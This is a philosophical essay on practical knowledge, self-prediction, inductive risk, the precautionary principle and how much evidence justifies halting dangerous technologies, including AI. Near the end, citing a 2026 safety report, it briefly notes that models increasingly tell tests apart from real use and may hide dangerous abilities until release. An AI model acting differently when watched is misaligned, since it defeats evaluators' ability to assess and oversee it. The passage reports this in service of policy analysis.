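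### Ten carbon copies

Donald Davidson raised the best-known objection to Anscombe in the 1970s. In his example, a man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He does not know that he is succeeding, or even believe it with any confidence. But if the tenth copy is coming out legibly, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally. So it seems that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.

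Many philosophers thought this decisive, but some now reply that whether the man knows he is making ten copies depends on whether he can correct his work. If he can check the copies, and make five more when only five are legible, he may well know. In the same way, a woman can know that she is crossing the street even though something may stop her before she reaches the other side. If the man has only one attempt, as in a copying contest, he does not know, but they say that ten good copies would then be too much of an accident for him to have made them intentionally.

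The second half of this reply is less convincing. An archer who hits a distant target with her only arrow seems to have hit it intentionally, however unsure she was. John Schwenkler's example of a man filling a cistern avoids the problem of accident. The man knows that several nearby cisterns are broken, but not which ones, and his happens to be sound. He is fully in control and fills it intentionally, yet he can hardly know that he is filling it, because he could easily have chosen a broken one.

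A safer claim is that people normally know what they are doing under some description, though not under every description that fits. Davidson accepted something like this, since the man making copies in his example at least knows that he is writing.

The single-attempt case also matters for dangerous technologies, though neither Davidson nor his critics had those in mind. Engineers can know that they are building a reactor. But if a safe reactor needs corrections that they will have no chance to make, they are in the same position as the man in the copying contest. They may intend to build a safe reactor and may succeed, but their intention does not give them knowledge that they are building a safe one.

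### Whether a decision needs evidence

"I am going to fail this exam" can be a forecast by a student who has not studied. It can also be a decision, if the student wants to fail in order to impress someone. Anscombe counted both as predictions in a broad sense, since either is false if the student passes. The student would justify the forecast with evidence that she will fail, and the decision with a reason for failing.

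Paul Grice objected in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971) that if an intention includes a belief about what one will do, and people may form that belief without sufficient evidence, then a decision is "a case of licensed wishful thinking". He held that people instead infer what they will do from what they have decided and what they know about their abilities. Sarah Paul developed this view in *How We Know What We're Doing* (2009). She explains that the knowledge feels immediate because people make the inference quickly and without noticing it. Critics reply that on this account a person knows her own actions much as an observer would, and that the account misses what is special about being the one who acts.

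David Velleman, in *Practical Reflection* (1989), tried to explain how a decision could provide its own evidence. He thought people have a strong desire to understand themselves. Someone who forms the thought that she will go to the store therefore has a motive to go, since going would make the thought true. Once she has decided, she has good evidence that she will go, though she had none before. Michael Bratman objected that the same desire should make people trip over a step whenever they expect to trip. Another case is someone who could leap a chasm only if she believed that she could. Her belief would make itself true, but forming it still looks like an act of faith.

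Kieran Setiya answers that people may form such beliefs without prior evidence when they know how to do what they intend. The shopper knows how to get to the store, but the leaper does not know how to clear the chasm. Berislav Marušić sets a weaker condition in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, he thinks a person can believe that she will do something without knowing that her intention will be effective, provided she knows that doing it is up to her.

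These philosophers were writing about individuals, but their dispute also bears on halts. Suppose a company has announced two pauses and cut both short. On Grice and Paul's view, its directors should doubt that they will keep a third, much as an outsider would. Marušić could answer that directors who treat the record as settling the matter are avoiding a choice that is still theirs.

Both seem partly right. The record is good evidence of the pressures that will return, and the directors should plan for them. The same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who intends to mail the bills on his way to work but knows he is forgetful. He should leave the bills by the front door. But the directors cannot learn from the record whether they should keep the third pause. A company also differs from a person in that today's directors may not be in charge in two years, and they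 can only forecast what their successors will do.

Anscombe's book ends with a case where what someone believes he will do differs from what he intends to do. According to the Gospels, St Peter heard that he would deny Jesus, insisted that he would not, and then did. *Anscombe on How St. Peter Intentionally Did What He Intended Not to* (Hubbs, 2018) examines her claim that the denial was intentional even though Peter intended not to make it. A company could similarly sincerely intend to maintain a pause while believing that it will eventually give in. Outsiders would need to know about that belief as well as the intention.

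### Can a chooser predict her own choice?

Some decision theorists have argued that a person who is still deliberating cannot assign probabilities to her options. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in the 1970s, and Isaac Levi summed it up as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

One of their arguments concerns bets. The price someone would pay for a bet on an event is commonly used to measure how probable she thinks the event is. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to a party, and staying at home is worth £5 more to her. If a bet pays £10 when she goes, she gains by buying it for anything under £5 and then going. Paying £5 for a £10 prize would normally indicate a probability of 50 per cent. But if the prize were £100, she would pay up to £95, which would indicate 95 per cent. So the price depends on the size of the prize and does not measure any opinion about what she will do.

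Spohn and Levi also thought such probabilities would be useless. A chooser compares what would follow from each option, and her chance of picking an option is not one of its consequences. Levi added that an option she is certain not to take is no longer a real option for her. If she were certain she would choose rationally, she would have to rule out every inferior option before comparing it with the others.

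Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), and Alan Hájek in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). The obvious weakness of the betting argument is that offering the woman a bet changes her situation. The bet may therefore measure her opinion badly, but that doesn't show she had no opinion, just as a small sample has a temperature even if the thermometer heats it and gives a bad reading. It would also be strange if she could agree with her friends at breakfast that the chance of her going was 80 per cent, but have no opinion once she began to think about whether to go.

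The decision theorist James Joyce takes a middle position. He allows a chooser to have probabilities for her own acts, but says that if she regards herself as free, those probabilities need not match the evidence she had beforehand. Her belief about what she will do can help cause her to do it.

The replies seem better than the original claim, particularly since people sensibly plan around their own likely lapses. But they do not refute the narrower claim that the probability of someone choosing an option is not a reason to choose it. If a developer is 90 per cent sure it will build a machine, that confidence is not a reason to build it.

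### Know-how and intervention

People also use "practical knowledge" for two other things, one of which is know-how. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He argued that skill cannot consist in consulting rules before acting, because a person can consult a rule well or badly, so doing that would require another rule, and so on without end.

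Anscombe's practical knowledge is different from know-how in Ryle's sense. Even while asleep, a surgeon knows how to operate, whereas practical knowledge lets her say, during an operation, that she is removing an appendix. Engineers gain much of their know-how by practice and correction, and Downer's "recursive practice" is this process carried out by a whole industry.

Practical knowledge is gained by changing something and seeing what follows. Suppose a plant has 100 old pumps and 100 new ones, and gives extra maintenance to 80 of the old and 20 of the new. The maintenance halves the yearly failure rate for both kinds, from 20 to 10 per cent for old pumps and from 4 to 2 per cent for new ones. But an observer who only counts failures will find that 8.4 per cent of the maintained pumps failed and 7.2 per cent of the others, so maintenance will seem to do harm. This happens because the staff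 gave most of the maintenance to old pumps, which were more likely to fail anyway.

An engineer who chose which pumps to maintain by tossing a coin would see failure rates of about 6 and 12 per cent. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, writes the probability of failure among pumps observed to be maintained as P(failure | maintenance), and the probability when maintenance is set by intervention as P(failure | do(maintenance)). The engineer knows which pumps she is maintaining because she decided to maintain them, but she has to count the broken pumps to learn how they turn out. Knowledge gained by intervention is therefore still observational knowledge in Anscombe's sense.

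If nobody can survive a failure, people cannot learn by causing it, or letting it happen, and then studying it. They also cannot gain the know-how that would have come from correcting it, though they keep whatever skill they gained from smaller failures and from tests of the parts. They still have practical knowledge, since a person switching on a machine that will kill her can know that she is switching it on. Neither Anscombe nor Ryle drew this inference from the three ideas, but it explains why a developer may be certain of what it is doing and have very little idea of what will happen.

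### "It will be built anyway"

A common argument against halting a dangerous technology is that someone else will build it. Anscombe did not discuss this argument, so what follows extends her distinction to it.

When an insurer with no part in developing a technology says "it will be built anyway", it is making a forecast, which should rest on evidence such as how many companies are working on the technology and how much they are spending. When one of those companies says it, the company is making a forecast about the others and also expressing a decision of its own.

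Suppose a developer thinks that each of its two rivals has a 60 per cent chance of building the machine, whatever anyone else does. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent. An insurer who thinks the same of all three companies gets 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. That is a reasonable forecast for the insurer, but the developer should not use it to decide whether to halt, because it includes a prediction of the developer's own choice. The developer should compare the 84 per cent chance that the machine is built if it halts with the certainty that the machine is built if it goes ahead.

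If all three companies go ahead because they expect the others to, every forecast comes true. Each company can then point to the other two as proof that it was right. But the forecasts came true only because the companies used them to justify going ahead. Acting on a forecast can also make it false, a problem central to the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's work on catastrophe.

Even a correct forecast would not be enough to justify building. Suppose both rivals are certain to go ahead, and each machine has a separate 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With three machines the total risk is about 2.97 per cent, and with two it is about 1.99 per cent. The developer could remove about a third of the risk by halting, although the technology would exist either way.

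The developer has a better argument if its machine would be safer than the others and would persuade both rivals to give up. One machine with a half per cent chance of catastrophe would be better than two with a 1 per cent chance each. But this argument requires evidence that the machine is safer and that the rivals would stop, and the observation that somebody will build one isn't evidence of either.

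A developer might also say that it only wants to keep up with its rivals and does not intend any harm. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. She considered a version in which he knows about the poison but says that he was only doing his job. If that is true, the poisoning may not be intentional. But Millgram (2026) points out in *The Intention of Intention* that she denied he could escape an accusation of murder just by saying that he had meant to earn his pay. He still knew that the water was poisoned, just as a developer that builds a machine it believes to be dangerous, purely to keep up, knows that it is adding to the danger.

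### One developer, two rivals and a government

Suppose the developer has one rival in its own country and another abroad. The developer's own decision can settle whether it will build, but not what its rivals do. To learn that, it has to look at what they buy, whom they hire and whether they have kept earlier promises. A rival's announcement that it will not build may express the rival's practical knowledge, but to the developer it is testimony, only as reliable as the rival is honest and self-controlled. Each rival is in the same position with respect to the other two companies.

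The government can know that it will refuse to license the machine by deciding to refuse. In this respect it is like Anscombe's director, who acts by giving orders, but the government would be foolish to go without reports, because it needs evidence to know whether the two domestic companies obey. It has no authority over the foreign rival, so it can only forecast what that company will do and try to influence it.

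The developer also has to consider whether its rivals would respond to a halt. If a public halt reduced each rival's chance of building the machine from 60 to 30 per cent, the chance that at least one of them built it would fall from 84 to 51 per cent. If the rivals instead saw an opportunity to get ahead, and their chances rose to 80 per cent each, the chance that at least one built it would rise to 96 per cent. A forecast based on the rivals' present plans may not account for these responses.

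A verified agreement could change the situation in two ways. Suppose the three companies agree not to build as long as inspectors find no sign that either of the others is building. The first change is in the evidence. Say the developer initially thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a given rival is building in secret, and that inspectors would discover a secret project nine times out of ten and never report one that did not exist. After a clean report, the chance is

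(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.13.

For two rivals, judged separately, the chance that at least one is building falls from 84 to about 24 per cent.

The second change is to the rivals' incentives. A company that would build only for fear of coming second no longer has that reason, and a company that expects inspectors to catch it has a new reason to stop. If this lowered the initial probability for each rival to 10 per cent, a clean report would lower it to about 1 per cent, and the chance that either rival was building would be about 2 per cent. All these numbers are invented, and much depends on the inspectors' success rate, which will be higher for a large plant than for a small laboratory.

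The agreement also relies on the stability of intentions, which Bratman emphasised. An intention settles a question that people do not normally reopen without good reason, so they and others can plan around it. If each company reconsidered the agreement every week, the others could not rely on it, however sincere the company was each time. But even a stable agreement does not give the developer practical knowledge of what its rivals are doing. When the three companies say "we are not building it", each knows its own part because it decided on it, and knows the other parts from the inspectors.

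### What intention cannot settle

The man at the pump can decide whether to pump, but his intentions don't affect whether the water is poisonous. If he doesn't know about the poison, he pumps intentionally and poisons people without knowing it. The director who builds a house by giving orders can say from those orders where he put the doors, but he can't tell from them whether the ground will bear the weight of the house.

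In the same way, a company can ensure that it does not build a machine by deciding not to, but it cannot make the design dangerous or harmless by deciding. A company that says "we will make it safe" may know that it will work hard on safety. But it can only predict whether that work will succeed, because success depends on how a physical object behaves, and the company's determination is only weak evidence of success.

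Weapons are at most a partial exception. The danger they pose depends partly on whether their owner means to use them, so an owner who has firmly decided never to fire a missile knows something about how dangerous it is. But she does not learn from her decision what the missile would do if it went off by accident, or whether someone else might steal it.

The same limit applies to a decision to halt. A government may be certain that it will not license a reactor, but that certainty is not evidence that the reactor would have melted down. The government has to justify the refusal with other evidence about the reactor, and by refusing it gives up whatever it might have learned from running the reactor.

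## How much evidence a halt requires

A government that wants to refuse a licence for a reactor will rarely have proof that the reactor is dangerous, and waiting for proof may mean waiting for a meltdown. But refusing a licence on every suspicion would block many useful reactors. How much evidence the government should require depends largely on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The cost of each mistake

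The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. A manufacturer should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

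Some critics replied that scientists could report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 5 per cent is the right figure. Heather Douglas added in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that similar judgements come much earlier in the work. In research on dioxin, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real tumours. A regulator who sees only the final count may not know whether the borderline slides were included.

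The same idea gives a simple rule for halting a technology. Suppose that halting a harmless technology costs *C*, that letting a dangerous one go ahead costs *H*, and that the correct choice costs nothing. If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected cost of going ahead is *pH*, and the expected cost of halting is (1 − *p*)*C*. Halting is therefore better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

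*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If *C* is 1 and *H* is 999, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. A government that halted 1,000 technologies, each exactly at this threshold, should expect to be wrong about 999 of them. It would lose 999 in total from those mistakes, the same amount it would save by halting the one dangerous technology.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes Douglas's example of hospitals and courts, which already set different standards for this reason. Suppose sending home a patient with a heart attack is 50 times as bad as keeping a healthy one overnight. A doctor should then admit anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. These ratios are invented, but emergency rooms do accept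 many false alarms, and courts do let some guilty people go.

The rule holds only if a halt would prevent all of the expected harm. If rivals would build the machine anyway, so that a halt prevents only a fraction *r* of that harm, the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + *rH*). With *r* at one tenth, the threshold rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. The rule also requires measuring both losses on one scale, which some defenders of precaution say is impossible.

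A low threshold is hard to meet with a clean record. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe in one period of use, then by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 periods without one to bring the upper bound on *p* down to 0.1 per cent. When *H* is much larger than *C*, the number of periods needed to meet the threshold is roughly 3*H*/*C*, so a technology that could do ten times as much harm needs a clean record ten times as long.

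### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Price thinks people often forget this reasoning in public debate because it has no slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation". He suggests "big bang, low bar", meaning that the more damage a failure could do, the less probable it has to be to warrant serious attention. As an example of forgetting this, he cites a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harm AI was already doing. Price argues that people who dismiss a possible catastrophe need to be much surer of their case than people who raise it, because wrongly dismissing one would do so much harm. He does not try to show that a catastrophe is likely.

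He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one accident per ten million flights. Even this limit seems generous, because a crash kills hundreds of people at most, and the acceptable risk falls as the possible harm grows.

Price also describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold would make the seals unsafe. NASA officials reacted as though the delay, not the launch, had to be justified, and Thiokol's managers overruled their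 engineers. Waiting for warmer weather would have done very little harm compared with the loss of seven lives, so by the rule above, even a modest doubt about the seals should have been enough to postpone the launch.

But Price's standard is for taking a danger seriously, which usually means giving up far less than a halt would. If a halt means a loss of 1 and a study a loss of 0.01, and the study would reveal the danger in time to prevent it, the threshold for the study is about 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Someone can therefore accept the slogan, support a good deal of research into a danger, and still think the evidence too weak for a halt.

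### Wordings of the precautionary principle

Laws and treaties seldom state a numerical threshold. Many use some version of the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of proof of harm does not by itself justify leaving a serious threat unaddressed. The best-known wording is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of academics and campaigners issued in 1998, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment.

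Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes both, along with a stricter wording from the philosopher Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). In *Dimensions of the Precautionary Principle* (1999), Per Sandin offers a way to compare them by identifying four parts that most versions share: a threat, some uncertainty about it, an action, and a command that sets how binding the action is.

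| Wording | Threat | Uncertainty | Action | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | No full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | Incomplete proof of cause and effect | Precautionary measures | People should take them |
| Steel's example | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phasing out or significant restriction | People should do it |

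The command makes a large difference. Under the Rio wording, a minister may refuse to act because a measure is too expensive or the threat too improbable, but not simply because scientists are unsure. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, and some critics call it trivial. The Wingspread wording requires action even when the threat is not serious, and it sets no limit on cost. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises a similar issue about a wording by the risk researcher Terje Aven. Without the limit to cost-effective measures, the principle can require caution where cost-benefit analysis would advise against it.

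The versions also differ on who bears the burden of proof. The Rio wording does not shift the burden. The Wingspread Statement places it on whoever proposes the activity, instead of on the public. In Steel's example, a critic must first show a plausible mechanism for the catastrophe, and the developer must then show that the mechanism would not operate.

Moving the burden of proof settles who must produce evidence, but not how much. As Weinberg pointed out, no experiment can prove something harmless, so requiring a developer to prove harmlessness would amount to a permanent halt. If the developer instead had to show that the probability of danger is below *C*/(*C* + *H*), they might succeed, at least with a technology that engineers understand well.

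People often complain that the principle is too vague to apply. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues reply in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* that it is no vaguer than other decision principles and can be made precise through elaboration and practice. That seems right, but it means most of the disagreement will be over how to specify the four parts.

### Whether precaution rules itself out

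Precautions can be dangerous too. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, mentions a new crop that would need less pesticide but might have unknown effects on the surrounding ecosystem. Under the Wingspread wording, farmers should not grow the crop because doing so raises a threat of harm. But without it they will go on spraying, which also raises a threat of harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, concludes that trying to take precautions against everything would be "paralyzing, forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all."

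Sunstein accepts spending money to protect against a small chance of disaster, and he thinks much of the spending against terrorism is worthwhile for that reason. But he objects to counting the risks on only one side. Suppose, for example, that a technology has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a harm of 1,000, and that halting it would mean a loss of 1 if it turned out to be harmless. The expected loss from going ahead is 5, and from halting about 1. But if the halt itself has a 1 per cent chance of leading to some other harm of 500, its expected loss rises to about 6, and going ahead is slightly better.

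Steel's answer is to require consistency. Anyone who uses a version of the principle to justify a precaution must also apply that version to the precaution itself, and cannot use the version if it rules the precaution out. Suppose the version covers only catastrophes with a plausible mechanism. If the crop could permanently destroy an ecosystem, and spraying does serious but limited harm, this version restricts the crop and allows the spraying. Steel also requires proportionality, which means that a precaution should suit how serious and plausible the threat is, and that people should prefer the cheaper of two equally effective precautions.

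This answers Sunstein when only one option threatens a catastrophe. It is less helpful with a case like sulphate injection, where unchecked warming and disrupted monsoons could both be catastrophic. Requiring better evidence of each mechanism might leave only one threat that qualifies, but it might also leave both or neither. Munthe also points out that preferring the cheaper precaution does not settle how much precaution to take.

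### Peterson's inconsistency theorem

Martin Peterson helped write the defence of the precautionary principle against the charge of vagueness, but he later attacked the principle on other grounds. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006), he proved two theorems meant to show that no version of it can serve as a rule for choosing between actions that may have fatal outcomes. "Fatal" here means only that an outcome is bad enough for the principle to apply. Boyer-Kassem focuses on the more general theorem, which derives a contradiction from four conditions.

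Total order requires that a decision-maker can rank all the available acts without cycles. Dominance requires that she never prefer an act to one whose outcomes are at least as good whatever happens. A precautionary condition requires her to prefer the act that is less likely to have a fatal outcome. It applies only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, their probability is more than negligible, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.

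Peterson introduced the remaining condition himself and called it Archimedean. If an act becomes less likely to have a very good outcome and more likely to have a merely good one, then under this condition some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for the change.

An example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel shows how the problem arises. One act has a 25 per cent chance of each of four results: +10, +5, −5 and −10. Another has chances of 15, 35, 35 and 15 per cent of the same results. Both acts average zero, so the second act's smaller chance of the best result balances its smaller chance of the worst, and an Archimedean decision-maker could be indifferent between them. But if −10 is the only fatal result, and ten percentage points is a large enough difference, the precautionary condition requires her to prefer the second act, so she cannot be indifferent.

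Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but rejects some of its conditions. He objects first that three of the four conditions compare the outcomes of acts, so the decision-maker must know all the possible outcomes. Many writers think the principle matters most under ignorance, when some possible outcomes are unknown. The theorem would not cover, for example, manufacturers' first use of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, because nobody was considering that damage at the time.

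His objection to the Archimedean condition seems stronger. Peterson himself says the idea behind the principle is that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if the possible benefit is enormous. Someone who believes this has no reason to accept that a change in the benefits can exactly offset a change in the risk of catastrophe.

The precautionary condition can also give results that few supporters of precaution would want, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose one act has twenty separate fatal outcomes with a 2 per cent chance each, and another has only one, with a 10 per cent chance. If all the outcomes are equally bad, the condition favours the first act, although it is four times as likely to end in disaster.

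In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson defended the theorem but accepted that the idea behind the Archimedean condition conflicts with the principle. Boyer-Kassem replied in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) that supporters of the principle then contradict only an idea they never believed.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since shown that a similar conflict arises without assuming dominance, even if people cannot rank all the acts or compare all the likelihoods. Suppose two drugs each have a 1 per cent chance of killing the patient, but one cures 90 per cent of patients and the other only 50. One of Peterson's versions of the principle treats acts with the same chance of a fatal outcome as equally acceptable, so a doctor could choose either drug, even though the one that cures more patients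 is clearly better.

Supporters can escape it by considering benefits whenever the risks of catastrophe are equal, and Stewart notes that they might reject this part of the principle. He also extends the more general theorem using weaker forms of the Archimedean condition. To avoid that result, supporters would presumably have to deny that benefits can ever make up for a meaningful increase in the chance of catastrophe. This position is consistent, but it could require them to give up any benefit, however large, for a modest reduction in risk. The *C*/(*C* + *H*) rule avoids this problem because it allows benefits and harms to offset each other, but many supporters of the principle would say that using it abandons precaution.

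### Imagined catastrophes and unlimited demands

If the size of a possible catastrophe can make up for its low probability, people can justify a halt by imagining something bad enough. As *H* grows without limit, *C*/(*C* + *H*) approaches zero, and any chance becomes sufficient. Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid banning that activity, because someone can imagine a catastrophe that follows from the ban. A ban on fossil fuels, for example, might conceivably lead to economic collapse and nuclear war.

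The obvious reply is to require some evidence before a possibility counts, such as the plausible mechanism in Steel's example. The collider's critics could meet this requirement, unlike someone who feared that the machine would anger a god, because physicists had published theories in which it would make black holes. But plausibility comes in degrees, and the requirement sets no threshold for how strong the evidence for a mechanism must be.

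Regulators often ignore risks below some very low probability, calling them *de minimis*. This rule excludes most imagined catastrophes, but people can divide one risk into many small ones. If a regulator ignores any risk below two in a million, a developer could present a one-in-a-thousand risk as a thousand separate risks of one in a million, and the regulator would ignore them all. Munthe adds that any cut-off is arbitrary. A cut-off also conflicts with the main reason for worrying about human extinction, which is that the harm is large enough to matter even when its probability is very low.

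Munthe asks how much time and money people should spend on finding out more. Someone who doesn't know whether a technology is safe can decide now or put off the decision and investigate. For ordinary risks, making a decision eventually becomes more important than being surer about it. If the possible harm is the end of everything valuable, that point never seems to come. Each such danger would be like a black hole, drawing in all the resources people might have spent on anything else. He thinks people who want to put extinction risks first should explain where they would stop, or else explain why they don't also go to church in case hell exists.

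If the harm, *H*, is finite, an expected-cost calculation limits how much it is worth giving up to remove the risk. A 0.1 per cent chance of a harm of 999 units justifies giving up no more than about 1 unit. But if *H* includes the lives of everyone who might ever be born, the limit may exceed the world's resources.

Munthe suggests two ways to stop. One is to look for an option that is "good enough", and to treat any spending on further caution as much harder to justify. He prefers an absolute standard for "good enough", though he does not say what it should be, because he finds that a standard relative to the other options fails in extreme cases. If people already live for 300 years, all the options may be good enough, and if they live for only 30, perhaps none is. A relative standard also fails when one of the outcomes is the end of humanity, since nothing short of total effort then looks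 like a compromise.

His other suggestion is to fix limits and exit conditions before starting. He thinks people are reluctant to start a large project without a clear end and just as reluctant to stop one they have begun, and that limits set in advance would help with both. The limits can be somewhat arbitrary, since their purpose is to get a reasonable amount of work done. Munthe finds this suggestion slightly more promising, and it is easier to put into practice. But it doesn't answer someone who sincerely believes the harm is unlimited, because she will ask why the investigators stopped when they did.

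### When nobody can defend a probability

The threshold rule needs a value for *p*, but not a precise one. If the threshold is 0.1 per cent and reasonable estimates run from 1 to 20 per cent, people can halt without agreeing on which estimate is right. If the estimates run from 0.0001 to 10 per cent, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and the rule gives no answer.

The philosopher Tom McClelland thinks people are in this position with the welfare of AI systems. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), he assumes that a system's interests matter morally only if it is sentient, meaning it has experiences that feel good or bad. A common proposal is to take inexpensive precautions once the probability of sentience passes some threshold. McClelland objects that any such probability is too uncertain for anyone to say with confidence which side of the threshold a system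 is on. He does not expect better tests to help much, because nobody can explain why any physical process produces experience.

Some philosophers have proposed avoiding the problem by not building systems whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland replies that people disagree about which systems those are. Some people are confident that current language models are not conscious, and others think the question is open. To apply the rule, people would first have to agree on how uncertain a system's consciousness is.

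McClelland proposes that, instead of asking whether an AI system is conscious, researchers could ask whether it has "valenced" states, which would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. If it has none, it is not sentient. He gives sharks as a comparable case. They are thought to lack the eye cells needed to tell colours apart, so even without knowing whether sharks are conscious, biologists can conclude that they don't experience colour. McClelland recommends not building AI systems that have valenced states.

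This works because sentience requires valenced states, so the probability of sentience cannot be higher than the probability of valenced states. If researchers can show that the probability of valenced states is below the threshold, they can conclude that the probability of sentience is too, without estimating it. But showing that a system probably has valenced states does little to establish whether it is sentient, and McClelland accepts that his proposal does not rescue the original threshold. His ban might stop many harmless systems. It is also hard to tell whether a language model has valenced states or has only learned from human writing to act as though it had them.

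The same method can help elsewhere when a catastrophe requires several conditions. Engineers can try to show that one of those conditions is very unlikely to hold. For example, they may be able to show that a plant never contains enough toxic gas to kill anyone outside it, even if they cannot estimate the chance of a leak.

People also draw opposite conclusions from the lack of a probability. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimating the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI is not meaningful because there is no past data to check the estimates against. They conclude that governments should avoid making commitments based on such estimates. But without a meaningful estimate, nobody can show that the probability is below the threshold either. Supporters of going ahead would need a separate reason to treat going ahead as the default.

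Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts that a numerical target borrowed from aviation would make little sense for AI, because researchers have no record of comparable failures, no complete list of ways to fail, and no reason to expect the systems to stay the same. He proposes that the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse, and that independent researchers should check it. In a small pilot, he found that none of ten AI alignment papers cited an independent check of its main claim. His proposal is a reasonable way to improve the evidence, but it sets no standard for when the evidence is good enough. Another possible response is to ignore probabilities and use maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

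### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments over AI. If they act too early, they may adopt policies that are useless or harmful and hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose people to serious harm. These are the two mistakes in the threshold rule, but the dilemma also involves time, because AI systems change quickly and evidence about them arrives slowly. By the time regulators understand one system, developers may have replaced it.

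Tests before release are supposed to supply some of this evidence, but Bengio and colleagues describe several ways they fall short. Models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up until after release. In one study, training language models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points but hardly changed their scores on standard tests. The errors included unsafe medical advice. Developers also keep much of what they know to themselves.

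Some companies have already acted without conclusive evidence. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. But safeguards cost a company much less than a halt, so these decisions don't show that the same evidence would justify a halt.

People who ask for evidence may also mean different things by it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence, as well as observed harm. If only observed harm counts, evidence could never justify preventing a failure that nobody would survive.

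In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise people who ask for strong evidence before any regulation. These include California governor Gavin Newsom, who said when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 that policy must rest on empirical evidence. They also criticise an article by seventeen researchers, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented disaster does not appear in the data until it happens. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

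The history is a good reason to be suspicious when an industry asks for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong in a particular case. The seventeen researchers also have a point, since a policy that commits a government to more usually has a higher *C*, which raises the threshold. Price's slogan is about *H*, and a higher *H* lowers the threshold. People who emphasise only *C* or only *H* will tend to ask for too much evidence or too little.

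Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by making them register large systems, report incidents, commission outside risk assessments or protect whistleblowers. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list fifteen such measures and say that many would cost developers little, since the largest companies have already promised to do similar things.

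They call the burden of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the possible harms. But a rule's burden should be compared with the harm the rule would prevent, and a register of AI systems might prevent very little by itself. Still, process rules impose so little burden that they should need much less evidence than a halt.

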